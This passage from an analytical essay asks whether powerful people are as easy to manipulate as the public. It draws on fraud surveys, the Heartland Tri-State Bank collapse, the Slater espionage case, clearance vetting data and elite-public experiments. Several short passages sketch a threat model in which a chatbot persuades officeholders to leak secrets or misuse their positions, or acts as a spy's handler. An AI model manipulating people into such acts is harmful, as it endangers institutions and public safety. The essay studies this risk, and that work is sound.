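Across all kinds of fraud, poorer people are more likely to lose money. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues surveyed 1,004 American adults in September 2025 for *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (2026). In the previous year, 19% of those earning under $50,000 had lost money to fraud, compared with 10% of those earning $100,000 or more and 14% of the whole sample. If people earning $100,000 or more count as well-placed, *r* is about 0.7. People with low incomes also reported fewer suspicious messages, which suggests that they are easier to deceive once a fraudster contacts them. But the survey counted only messages that recipients found suspicious, and people who are easily deceived would find fewer messages suspicious.

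Fontes and colleagues also described the same offer to everyone they surveyed, so the results don't depend on whom fraudsters target. The offer was an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years, which no honest seller could promise. 63% said they would definitely or probably invest, including 74% of people earning over $100,000 and 58% of those earning under $50,000.

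Part of this gap probably reflects who has money to invest. In another survey, limited to investors, the FINRA Foundation found a difference of just four percentage points between the same income groups. Experience did seem to help. DLN News (2025) reports that 40% of investors with at least ten years' experience would take the offer, compared with just over 60% of those with less. But respondents risked no money by saying yes to an imaginary offer, and accepting an offer that most people accept doesn't show that someone is unusually susceptible.

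### Overconfidence and missing victims

Of the high earners whom Fontes and colleagues surveyed, 79% were confident that they could spot a fraud, and 74% would have taken the fraudulent offer. Kieffer and Mottola suggest that financial knowledge may lead to overconfidence, which would explain why it fails to protect people. They cite one study in which overconfidence was a risk factor for fraud, but add that it did not test whether financial knowledge leads to fraud through overconfidence. However, the victims in the survey by Fontes and colleagues were less confident than other people (42% against 76%), perhaps because they had learned from losing money.

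In *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims*, Rand, McCrae and Martin (2025) compared overconfident investors, who thought they knew more than they did, with knowledgeable ones. Both groups shared traits with fraud victims. The overconfident investors were more comfortable with high risks, while the knowledgeable ones traded more often and held more of their money in shares. The overconfident investors, not the knowledgeable ones, favoured background checks on financial professionals. The study did not measure who had lost money to fraud, so it cannot settle whether overconfidence matters more than knowledge.

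All these comparisons also depend on finding the victims. When the NASD researchers asked people with verified losses whether anyone had defrauded them, only 20% to 60% said yes, depending on the wording. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local organisation that handles complaints about companies. If people with a reputation to protect are least willing to admit a loss, both surveys and complaint files will make the powerful look harder to fool than they are.

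### When the money belongs to an employer

The FTC and the FBI publish victims' ages but not their incomes or occupations. The closest evidence about occupation comes from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a chief executive or other official and tells an employee to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints, with losses of $3.05 billion. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, six times the average for all internet crime. People in their forties (5,090 complaints) and fifties (4,910), who are more likely to control a company's payments, each filed about four times as many complaints as people in their twenties (1,250).

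These figures cannot be used to estimate *r*, because the person who files the complaint may not be the one who was fooled, and nobody knows how many employees ignored similar emails. They do show that thousands of people a year who can move large sums of someone else's money fall for a false request. Vetting would not have excluded most of them, because an employee can believe that the boss has ordered a payment without being delusional, aggrieved or easily flattered. Checks would help more, because a phone call to the boss would expose many of these frauds.

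Few people mention AI in the complaints. The FBI counted 135 such complaints about business email compromise, with losses of $30 million, compared with $632 million for investment fraud. It believes many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI is involved.

### From fraud to AI persuasion

The fraudsters in the recordings that the NASD researchers studied had to learn about each target by telephone. According to the FBI, investment scammers now use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target. Someone who has used a chatbot for months may already have told it about their beliefs, ambitions and bereavements. AI also weakens the link between wealth and targeting. When it costs almost nothing to approach another person, a manipulator has less need to choose between targets, and each person's likelihood of accepting the offer matters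 more. For investment fraud, the best available estimate is that this likelihood hardly varies with income.

However, most fraud victims lose their own money rather than misuse an office. They expect to gain, usually break no rule, and often need nobody else's agreement. An official who leaked a file or released a dangerous sample at a chatbot's urging would have to ignore training, risk prison and perhaps knowingly endanger other people. Many people who would buy a worthless investment would refuse to do that, so fraud rates probably overstate how many officeholders a chatbot could persuade to misuse their positions. Business email compromise is an exception because the harmful act looks like part of the job.

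Losing money to fraud can also lead people to misuse their positions. Someone who has put all his savings into a fraudulent scheme, and believes one more payment will release the profits, has a strong motive to use other money he controls, as the head of a small Kansas bank did.

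## How a scam victim who ran a bank got past its controls

Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, a farming town of about 2,000 people. In the summer of 2023 he sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to scammers, believing he would soon collect a fortune in cryptocurrency, and the bank failed within weeks. He was susceptible, and he was also well-placed if the power to destroy a small bank is enough to qualify. American law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, so the public has an account of how each control around him performed.

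### From a small investment to the bank's money

Hanes had worked at the bank and its predecessor since 1993, and in 2011 he led the local investors who bought it. His lawyer's *Sentencing Memorandum* (Stang, 2024) lists a near-perfect university record, three years at a graduate school of banking, testimony before Congress and no previous convictions. He also chaired the Kansas Bankers Association. In *Victim or Perpetrator?*, Engen (2025) recalls a 2022 interview in which Hanes named awareness of cryptocurrency as a top priority for his board. Knowing the subject did not protect him, just as it did not protect the fraud victims who did well on financial questions.

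In late 2022, someone investigators have never identified began discussing cryptocurrency with him on WhatsApp. This began a scam known as "pig butchering", because the scammer fattens the victim before the slaughter. The scammer spends weeks or months building a relationship, then mentions an investment. The victim tries a small sum on a website or app that the scammer secretly controls, sees large but fake profits, and deposits more. Then a problem appears, and the victim has to make another payment to "unfreeze" the money already in the account. Each payment makes the truth harder to admit, because stopping means accepting that all the money is gone, while one more payment seems likely to recover it.

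Hanes began with small sums of his own around the start of 2023. BankBeat (2024), citing the plea agreement, reports that he took $30,000 from a local church in January. In April he took another $10,000 from the church and $10,000 from an investment club. He also used about $60,000 from his daughter's college fund. His lawyer put his personal losses at more than $1.1 million, most of it in stock in the bank's parent company.

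On 17 May he had the bank wire $5,000, and two weeks later $1.5 million. By 7 July the total had reached $47.1 million. *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), counts 10 wires. Prosecutors counted 11 at sentencing, according to the FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison*. The difference appears to be the $5,000 wire.

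The bank had only $13.7 million in capital, so it borrowed much of the money. It drew about $24 million from its credit lines at another bank and $21 million from a federal home loan bank, which lends to member banks. Kansas regulators closed Heartland on 28 July 2023. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement, and in August 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to more than 24 years (293 months) in prison.

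Hanes did not want to ruin the bank, and seems to have expected to put the money back. NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison* (2024) quotes his former neighbour Brian Mitchell, who says Hanes told him long after the bank had failed that he could have recovered the money with two more months. The scammer did not have to start by asking Hanes to steal from his employer, because Hanes used his own savings and his church's first.

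### What each control did

The bank let any one sender wire up to $5 million a day until 24 June, when the board lowered the limit to $3 million. The table combines BankBeat's list of wires with those limits, leaving out the first $5,000.

| Date in 2023 | Amount wired | Daily limit | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | $1.5 million | $5 million | none |
| 31 May | $1.5 million | $5 million | none |
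| 2 June (two wires) | $6.7 million | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| 14 June | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 20 June | $1.4 million | $5 million | none |
| 23 June | $10.3 million | $5 million | $5.3 million |
| 27 June | $3.3 million | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| 5 July | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| 7 July | $4.4 million | $3 million | $1.4 million |

Senior employees bypassed the limit on six of the nine days, at Hanes's instruction. The Federal Reserve OIG believes that the bank would not have sent the wires that ruined it if staff had followed its policies. That is probably right if following them meant rejecting the oversized requests outright. But a daily limit mainly gives people time to notice a problem. If staff had instead sent the maximum allowed on each of those days, $28.4 million would still have left the bank, about twice its capital.

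The policy of 24 June also required more than one employee to complete each wire and an officer to approve it. By then, $31.4 million had already gone. Employees followed the two-person rule for the remaining three wires, but the bank still lost the money. The chief financial officer and the other employees who approved the payments all worked for Hanes.

Staff were also supposed to tell the authorities about suspicious transactions, and the bank's policy required a suspicious-activity report for abuse by an insider, whatever the amount. These wires were far larger than usual and went to a cryptocurrency platform, which was strange for a bank that mostly lent to farmers. Yet the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had assessed whether to report them. The chief financial officer was responsible for filing such reports, and according to Engen had signed off on eight of the wires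 and also sat on the board. One person therefore had a part in officer approval, suspicious-activity reports and board oversight, which were separate safeguards on paper. The officer filed the first report on 24 July, 17 days after the last wire.

Outside examiners visited the bank four times between 2017 and 2022. Each time they judged its internal controls adequate and gave it an overall rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In 2019 they told the board to document its yearly review of the wire limits, which it did. But they came too rarely to catch a theft that took less than six weeks, and their last routine examination began in June 2022, months before the scam. The quarterly financial report for March showed a healthy bank, and the next one was not due until 30 July, two days after the bank closed.

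### Why the staff went along

Examiners had described Hanes as a "dominant official" in their 2017 and 2022 reports. He had spent about 30 years at the bank, was one of its larger shareholders and took part in its daily operations. He was also a leading figure in the town. Regulators told the inspector general that small banks often have a dominant official and that this is not necessarily a cause for concern.

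The Federal Reserve OIG concludes that Hanes's position made employees reluctant to question the wires or report them sooner. One interviewee said that when an insider abuses a bank with a dominant official, most of the employees involved say they were following that official's orders. A junior loan officer who asked for $10 million to be sent to a cryptocurrency account would presumably have had to explain himself to someone more senior. Estimates of risk therefore can't assume that checks stop the boss as often as they stop ordinary employees.

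The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though. The inspector general's staff interviewed officials from the Federal Reserve and other regulators, not the bank employees who approved the wires, and the regulators said only that employees "may have been hesitant". Those regulators had also rated the bank's controls as adequate, so they had some reason to prefer an explanation based on Hanes's personality. Deference was also only part of the explanation, because Hanes lied to staff and directors about what the wires were for, and the inspector general thinks employees did not know enough about cryptocurrency scams to recognise one.

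Other people's responses to Hanes give some support to the explanation. On 5 July he asked Mitchell, his neighbour and a large customer of the bank, to lend him $12 million for ten days in return for $1 million. He showed Mitchell an account on his phone that appeared to hold about $40 million. Mitchell told him it was a scam, refused the loan and advised him to fly to Hong Kong, where the money supposedly was, and collect a cheque. Hanes had employees wire another $8 million the same day.

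The following week, a worried employee told Mitchell that Hanes had wired money out of the bank. Mitchell told a director that night, and the bank fired Hanes within days. Before he was fired, Hanes had asked the board to borrow another $18 million, which he said would save the bank, and the directors unanimously refused. Another bank turned down his request for a $69 million loan. The customer, the directors and the other bank all refused him, and none of them reported to him.

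But they also had better information. Hanes had told Mitchell about the cryptocurrency, and by the time of the vote he had admitted to the board where the money had gone. Earlier, when a director heard about one unusually large wire, Hanes said he was helping a young borrower, and the director believed him. The two institutions that lent Heartland $45 million did not work for Hanes either, but the bank had good ratings and its latest accounts showed no sign of trouble.

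### Would a tiered rule have stopped him?

A senior regulator suggested to the inspector general that banks use tiered approval, in which the permission needed for a wire depends on its size and on who asks for it. An officer's request above a certain amount would go to the board. Heartland had no such rule. The inspector general thinks one might have given the directors a chance to detect and prevent the losses.

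Unlike Heartland's two-person rule, which relied on people Hanes could fire, board approval would have left the decision to people with power over him. He would also have had to give his false explanations to several people at once, for one large payment after another. But the directors trusted him too. One of them told Engen that his father, the chairman, had thought of Hanes as the bank's star quarterback. Six of the nine directors came from outside the bank, mostly farmers and small-business owners. They might well have approved the first few wires, but they would probably have refused before the tenth.

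The inspector general's two recommendations were that the Federal Reserve inform banks about cryptocurrency scams and train examiners to recognise them. The review did not formally recommend tiered approval. The two recommended steps might help against another scam of this kind, but would do less against a persuader with a different story.

### How far the damage went

Heartland had about $139 million in assets. KCUR's *‘Huge scam’ in rural Kansas town fells fourth U.S. bank this year* (2023) describes it as the smallest American bank to fail in a year, and the state's bank commissioner said no other banks were affected. Depositors lost nothing, because another Kansas bank took over their accounts, and the branches reopened three days later. The deposit insurance fund lost about $54 million. Shareholders lost around $9 million, but a judge awarded them more than $8 million that the FBI had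 recovered. These losses are far below the catastrophe threshold that Clymer and colleagues use.

The chief financial officer did alert regulators, on 21 July, and they closed the bank in an orderly way a week later. This fits the reassuring view, since somebody in the institution eventually spoke up and other institutions contained the harm. But the last wire had gone out two weeks before the alert. Refusals by Mitchell, the board and the other bank kept Hanes from sending more, but Hanes's bank also had little left to send, with only about $700,000 of its $24.7 million credit line unused by the last week of July. The bank's size largely explains why the loss was small by the standards of a catastrophe.

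It is hard to say how this would apply to larger institutions. The chief executive of a large bank has access to far more money, but more people stand between him and a wire transfer, including some whose careers do not depend on him. Engen considers Heartland's policies similar to those of most community banks, if not better, so the case is probably a fair guide to small banks run by one trusted person. It is weaker evidence about a central bank or a weapons laboratory.

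### How common such people are

The Hanes case shows that a person can be both easy to manipulate and in a position of power. Hanes had decades of good conduct and had passed every examination, and vetting can offer little more reassurance than that. He had a long private correspondence with the scammer about money, which his job gave him power over. The scammer, who was human as far as anyone knows, brought down the bank using only messages.

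The case doesn't show how often people are both susceptible and powerful, so it can't be used to estimate the overlap ratio *r*. An estimate would require comparing the share of bank chiefs who are susceptible with the share of other people who are. Engen cites a University of Texas estimate that pig-butchering scammers have stolen up to $75 billion since 2020. Scammers working on that scale have presumably contacted many bankers, but nobody has counted how many ignored them.

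No one has counted the bankers who lost less and kept quiet. The public knows the details of this case because the bank collapsed and the loss passed the threshold for an inquiry. Hanes repaid the church and the investment club before federal prosecutors charged him. If he had stopped in April and repaid them then, he might still be running the bank, and no survey or court record would include him.

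To do this much damage, Hanes also needed employees to send the wires and lenders to supply the money. But someone with access to secrets can give them away without a colleague's help.

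## How a cleared military employee gave secrets to an online contact

David Slater retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. In August 2021 he took a civilian job with the Air Force at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, with a Top Secret clearance. Between February and April 2022, he told someone on a foreign dating site what he had learned in classified briefings about Russia's war in Ukraine. The contact claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

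He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in July 2025, and prosecutors dropped two other counts. In October a federal judge fined him $25,000 and sentenced him to 70 months in prison, the bottom of the range the prosecution and defence had agreed on, according to Fortune (2025).

### The requests

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) quotes nine messages that the contact sent between 7 March and 21 April 2022. In the first, the contact asked only whether Slater believed a report about the number of Russian troops in Ukraine. Four days later the contact asked what the screens showed "in the special room". On 15 March the contact called him "my secret informant love" and thanked him for news that NATO members were travelling by train, which he had passed on before Ukrainian media announced it. The contact then asked whether NATO and President Biden had a secret plan to help Ukraine.

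Slater sent classified information about military targets on 28 March and about Russian military capabilities on 13 April. The next day, the contact thanked him for the news that two American officials were going to Kyiv. By 21 April the contact knew his shifts, and said that he was in the operations centre that day and must be hearing interesting things.

The early questions were ones any worried Ukrainian might ask a friend in the American military. Like the small first deposits in the scam Hanes fell for, they made the later requests seem like a small step. They also gave Slater a flattering role as the secret agent of a woman whose country was under attack.

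However, prosecutors chose which messages to quote, and the indictment includes nothing that Slater wrote, so it doesn't show how much he offered without being asked. It also contains nothing about his private life. He may have been lonely or grieving, or simply enjoyed the attention. The Associated Press's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025) notes that court documents don't specify whether the contact was working for Ukraine or Russia.

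Training did not help Slater, just as knowing about cryptocurrency had not helped Hanes. In three days in August 2021, Slater took seven courses on handling sensitive information, two of them about recognising and reporting foreign spies. He also signed an agreement acknowledging that a leak could cause irreparable injury to the United States. Seven months later, he sent the information about military targets. In the Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, the US attorney for Nebraska says that Slater's years of military experience should have made him suspicious.

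### Access without authority

Strategic Command oversees the American nuclear arsenal, as Task & Purpose notes. The charges concern information Slater heard in briefings, which could be useful to an enemy. He could not give orders, and the charges describe no authority over weapons, troops or targets.

There were also limits on what he could tell. The briefings went up to Top Secret, but the information he admitted sharing was Secret. American rules use "Top Secret" for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and "Secret" for information that could cause "serious damage". Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information at that level that they need for their job, and some of it requires further permission.

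Slater was clearly well-placed if that means having access to Top Secret information, but probably not if it means being able to cause thousands of deaths. Leaked information about military targets can get people killed, but only if someone else acts on it. In *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, an article for the Air Force's investigators, Brading says the information could have undermined national security but does not describe any actual damage.

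### What vetting looks for

Before granting a clearance, American officials investigate the applicant's past and weigh it against thirteen guidelines. They include foreign ties, debts, criminal and personal conduct, drug use and psychological conditions. ClearanceJobs (2023), a recruitment site for people with clearances, also lists alcohol, sexual behaviour and outside activities.

Investigators used to repeat this exercise every several years, which left long gaps. Continuous vetting is meant to close them. Computers check records such as arrests and debts, and alert security staff when something new appears. The Performance Accountability Council is the government body in charge of the reform. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) describes a combination of these automated checks, information from the person's agency, and inquiries that follow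 a schedule or a particular event.

In December 2024, the head of DCSA, the agency that runs most background checks, said that about four million clearance holders were enrolled in the system, according to Defense One (2025). In February 2026, the agency extended Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file, to more employees of defence contractors (DCSA, 2026). At the end of June, it stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Clearance holders must still update their background forms every five years.

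*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, calculates that continuous vetting produced about 1.13 alerts per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025, counting only alerts that security staff could act on and did not already know about. At that rate, a full year would produce about 4.5 alerts per 100 people. An alert is only a reason to look further, and most people who trigger one presumably keep their jobs.

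The alerts are difficult to follow up. Between April and June 2026, the number of cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for that quarter, the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the system works. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed for 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

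### Crises that begin after the clearance

Background checks are best at finding past trouble, but *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) argues that organisations rarely hire someone who already intends to spy. More commonly, an employee's circumstances change later and make spying seem reasonable. A study of espionage published by the CIA describes personality, crisis and opportunity as reinforcing one another. For example, people with certain personality problems tend to lose jobs and have other crises more often.

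The most detailed public evidence comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre that has collected espionage cases for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes the 209 known offenders whose cases met the centre's criteria. They include leakers and people who stole trade secrets, as well as spies in the usual sense. The centre's staff searched press reports and court papers for signs of personal problems in the six months before each person began offending.

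| Problem or change in the six months before | Offenders (of 209) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

One person can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up. The counts are probably too low, because a journalist covering a spy trial has little reason to mention, for example, that the defendant's mother had died. The data also lack a comparison group. Many people with clearances get divorced or fall into debt and never betray anything, so the figures don't show how much a crisis raises the risk.

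They do suggest that continuous vetting is likely to catch crises that leave official records. Debt, by far the most common problem on the list, shows up in credit records, and a divorce leaves a court file. But an affair, a bereavement or months of loneliness may leave no official trace, and a profile on a foreign dating site leaves none.

Vetting relies heavily on people to report their own relationships with foreigners, and someone in love with the person they should be reporting has a strong reason to lie. Herbig describes Benjamin Bishop, another retired Army lieutenant colonel with a Top Secret clearance at a major military headquarters, this one in Hawaii. In 2011, when he was 59 and his wife and daughter were living in Utah, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference, and they became lovers. She asked for help with her research, and he took classified documents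 home to answer her questions. He told her about nuclear war plans, missile defences and early-warning radar. The rules required him to disclose the relationship, but he listed her on the form under a masculine version of her name.

Colleagues are supposed to notice what the records miss, but only 16 of the 209 offenders reportedly began behaving very differently before they started spying, although the sources are patchy here too. Colleagues who do notice something often don't report it. In a 1994 poll that Herbig cites, about half of Americans said they would try to talk a co-worker out of breaking security rules before reporting them.

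### How rare the known cases are

Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 67 began offending between 1990 and 2015, and 37 of those held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year. According to the NCSC's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019, and 2,949,756 of them had access. The smaller number is the better denominator for calculating a rate, because the others had no access to classified information.

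| Clearance | Known offenders who began in 1990–2015 | People with access in 2019 | Known offenders per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 26 | 1.25 million | 0.80 |
| Secret or Confidential | 11 | 1.70 million | 0.25 |
| All | 37 | 2.95 million | 0.48 |

So roughly one person in two million with access starts spying each year and is eventually caught. Over a thirty-year career, this is about one in 70,000. The calculation is rough because it divides cases from 1990 to 2015 by a 2019 count of people with clearances, and that number changes over time.

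Cases like Slater's are rarer still. Of the 67 recent offenders, 60% volunteered, so nobody had to persuade them. Money was the most common motive. Herbig also codes "ingratiation" as a motive, meaning trying to win the favour of a relative, friend, lover or handler (the intelligence officer who manages a spy). It played some part for 22 of the 67, compared with 12 of the 74 who began in the 1980s and 6 of the 68 who began earlier. But it was the main or only motive for just seven people in 26 years, or about one every four years, and some of those seven may not have had clearances.

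All these rates are lower bounds because, as Herbig acknowledges, some espionage has never been made public and some has never been discovered. Discovery can also take decades. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal, in 2008 for giving documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985. Marta Rita Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013. More people who began spying shortly before 2015 may still be discovered.

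The true rate is the detected rate divided by the share of spies who are caught. If the authorities catch half of them, about one person in a million starts spying each year. If they catch one in ten, the rate is about five in a million, or 14 people a year among those with access. Nobody knows the real share. Even at the higher rate, very few people with clearances would betray secrets in any given year.

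It would also make them extremely hard to find in advance. At the rates above, continuous vetting would produce about 90,000 alerts for every known offender, most of them about debts, arrests and other problems that never lead to espionage.

### Rare betrayals or rare approaches?

The low rate may well be due in part to vetting, as the reassuring view holds, since rejecting people with heavy debts or a record of breaking rules should remove some of those who are easiest to recruit. Vetting would then lower the overlap ratio *r* among people with access to secrets. But we can't tell from the rate by how much, because there is no comparable group of unvetted people with the same access. The threat of a long prison sentence probably also deters many people whom vetting misses.

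Espionage cases may also be rare partly because, as with fraud, few people with clearances ever receive a serious approach. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with access, or about 3,000 people, receives a skilled and patient approach each year. If all 1.4 known offenders a year came from that group, about one in 2,100 of those approached would have given in and been caught. If a persuader could approach everyone, the same rate would produce about 1,400 such cases a year. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and many offenders volunteered without being approached, but the example shows why a low rate of espionage does not prove that people are hard to persuade.

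The difference between clearance levels fits this explanation. People with Top Secret access go through a more thorough investigation than those with Secret access, yet their known rate of espionage is about three times as high. Their information is worth more, so foreign intelligence services have more reason to pursue them and they have more to sell. The authorities may also watch them more closely and so catch a larger share of those who spy.

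Handling a spy takes a lot of work. Herbig says handlers manage the spy's anxieties, deal with crises and encourage the spy to carry on, and that the relationship can become intensely emotional. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, complained to his handlers in 2000 when they did not answer him, writing, "I hate silence." AI could do much of a handler's work, so people with clearances may receive more approaches than they did in the years Herbig studied.

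Approaching more people would also be riskier for the persuader. People with clearances have to report suspicious foreign contacts, so if thousands received similar affectionate messages, some would report them and security officers could warn the rest. To stay hidden, a manipulator would have to approach fewer people or vary the messages widely. This defence works much less well against a chatbot that the person chose to talk to, because there is no suspicious stranger to report.

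Americans who work with nuclear weapons need a clearance and also come under the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program. Supervisors and medical staff keep assessing whether each person is fit for the work, and can suspend someone over a medical problem, heavy drinking or a family crisis. Unlike a search of court and credit records, the program requires someone who knows the employee to watch for grief or exhaustion, and lets them act before the employee breaks any rule. But it is also far more intrusive than a records search, and would be hard to extend to three million people.

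A persuader who needs the cooperation of one particular officer will very likely fail, because almost everyone with a clearance keeps secrets for an entire career. The low rate is less reassuring if any of 1.25 million people with Top Secret access would do, because the persuader can fail with nearly all of them and still succeed. As far as the public record shows, Slater's case is of the second kind, since nothing in the indictment suggests that the contact needed him in particular.

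Some of the most powerful people never go through this screening. Members of Congress can see classified information without a background investigation because winning an election gives them access.

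## Experiments that compare political elites with the public

Politicians who gain access to secrets by winning an election may still be harder to manipulate than the average person. People who win and keep office deal with lobbyists, rivals and cranks every week, and the most gullible might soon lose their seats. If politics selects for people who are hard to mislead, or makes them so, *r* would be below 1 for politicians even without vetting. Political scientists have tested parts of this idea by running the same experiments on officeholders and ordinary citizens.

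### How a paired experiment works

The researchers prepare two versions of a question and randomly decide who gets which. For example, half of the participants might read a poll showing that most Americans want tougher sanctions on Russia before saying whether they agree, while the other half answer without seeing the poll. The difference in support between the two halves is the effect of the poll, which is called the "treatment". In a paired experiment, the researchers measure this effect separately among the public and among elites, here meaning people such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. If the poll raises support by ten points among the public and six among elites, the gap is four points, and the researchers calculate whether chance could easily have produced a gap that large.

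The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 experimental comparisons of political elites and the public for *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). The two groups responded significantly differently in 39 of them (24%). Even if the groups never differed, about eight of 162 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so Kertzer also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test and limits the share of false positives among the results that pass. After the correction, only 19 differences (12% of the 162) remained significant.

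This similarity counts against the idea that politicians are unusually hard to sway only if the treatment persuaded both groups. They would also respond alike if it persuaded nobody.

### Treatments that moved nobody

Guntermann and Lenz (2022) show in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that Kertzer's data contain a lot of the second kind. They read the 26 underlying studies and dropped 23 of the 162 comparisons because these did not test a real political treatment. Twelve of the 23 came from a study of newspaper opinion pieces and measured readers' views on issues the piece had not discussed, where the original researchers expected no effect. Guntermann and Lenz then averaged near-duplicates from the same study, which reduced the remaining 139 comparisons to 90. The share of significant differences rose to 36%, or 23% after the correction.

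They then found that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public's answers, and only 30 on those of elites. Their text gives these counts out of 139, but a figure caption suggests that they averaged the duplicates before counting, which would make the total 90. The share is therefore probably about a third rather than a fifth. Either way, most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group.

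If researchers show an article to 100 officials and 1,000 citizens and nobody reads past the first line, the researchers will find no effect in either group and learn nothing about which is easier to persuade. Small samples cause a similar problem because they can hide a real effect. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for. Elite samples are often especially small, since few legislators have time for surveys.

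Guntermann and Lenz found that, after the correction, elites and the public responded significantly differently to 43% of the 28 treatments that had moved the public and 63% of the 30 that had moved elites. This was true of only 7% of the treatments that had moved neither group. The similarity that Kertzer found therefore depends heavily on treatments that moved neither group.

The 43% and 63% are probably too high, though. They are based only on cases in which one group moved significantly, which favours cases where chance exaggerated that group's response. An exaggerated response is more likely to differ from the other group's. Guntermann and Lenz think there are too few cases for strong conclusions, and call for more experiments with treatments that demonstrably work.

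### Which group moves more

The counts of significant differences include gaps in both directions, so a significant difference does not show that elites resist more. Elites may have moved less than the public, more, or in the opposite direction. In one of the studies, by Steven Rosenzweig, citizens correctly thought that voters would punish a candidate who supported political violence, while politicians wrongly thought that, if anything, it might help.

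The sanctions example above comes from an experiment that Peez describes in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 253 US executive staffers and 1,004 members of the public said whether they supported increasing sanctions on Russia. Before answering, a randomly chosen part of each group read about polling in which 80% of the public was in favour. This raised support by 15.6 percentage points among the public but by only 8.3 among the staffers.

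Part of this apparent resistance arises because there were fewer staffers left to persuade. Without the poll, 68.0% of them already supported more sanctions, compared with 54.8% of the public. The increase was equal to about 26% of the staffers who were not already in favour, and 35% of the citizens who were not. The staff sample is also small. If half of the staffers saw the poll, the margin of error on their 8.3-point increase is roughly 11 points either way, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

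Peez also found that the gaps shrank when he compared the staffers with demographically similar citizens. That is the right comparison for studying whether working in government changes people. But *r* requires the unadjusted comparison, because it covers all differences in persuadability between powerful people and the population, including any difference that arises only because officials are older or better educated.

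In 2018, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues ran the same experiment on the public and on foreign policy elites. Participants read about an African country that had invaded its neighbour and was killing civilians. Half read that NATO supported military action against the invaders, and half read that NATO opposed it. Public support for sending American forces was 19 points higher when NATO was in favour, and the effect on elites was not significantly different. The elites included congressional and executive branch staff, but also academics and journalists, so many had influence rather than authority.

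The elites were much worse at predicting how other people would respond. They thought NATO's support would raise public approval by four points, but it raised it by 19. Across 24 foreign policy questions asked between 2004 and 2024, their estimates of public opinion had almost no correlation with the real figures (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation). An official who follows polls but has a poor sense of public opinion would find it hard to spot a false poll.

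However, polls and NATO's position are legitimate reasons to change one's mind. Taking them into account does not make someone susceptible in the sense used here, which requires a harmful belief or act that most people would resist.

### Mistakes that politicians make

Other experiments test for errors of reasoning. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians answered on tablets and laptops during hour-long interviews, according to *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), an article by two of the researchers. Several thousand citizens answered the same questions online.

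*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports the results of four decision problems. In the first, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. Some read about the lives each option would save and others about the lives that would be lost, although the outcomes were identical. In the second, participants decided whether to extend a disappointing government loan programme. In the third, they chose between two economic plans, one of which was described as the current policy. In the fourth, they chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum after two years.

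| Response | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky option when reading about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the risky option when reading about lives lost | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the plan presented as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

Changing the wording shifted politicians by 39 points and citizens by 35, so experience in office gave no visible protection. Only the difference on the loan programme is clearly larger than chance would produce. Sheffer and colleagues also report that politicians favour current policy more than citizens do, by three points, which is within the margin of error.

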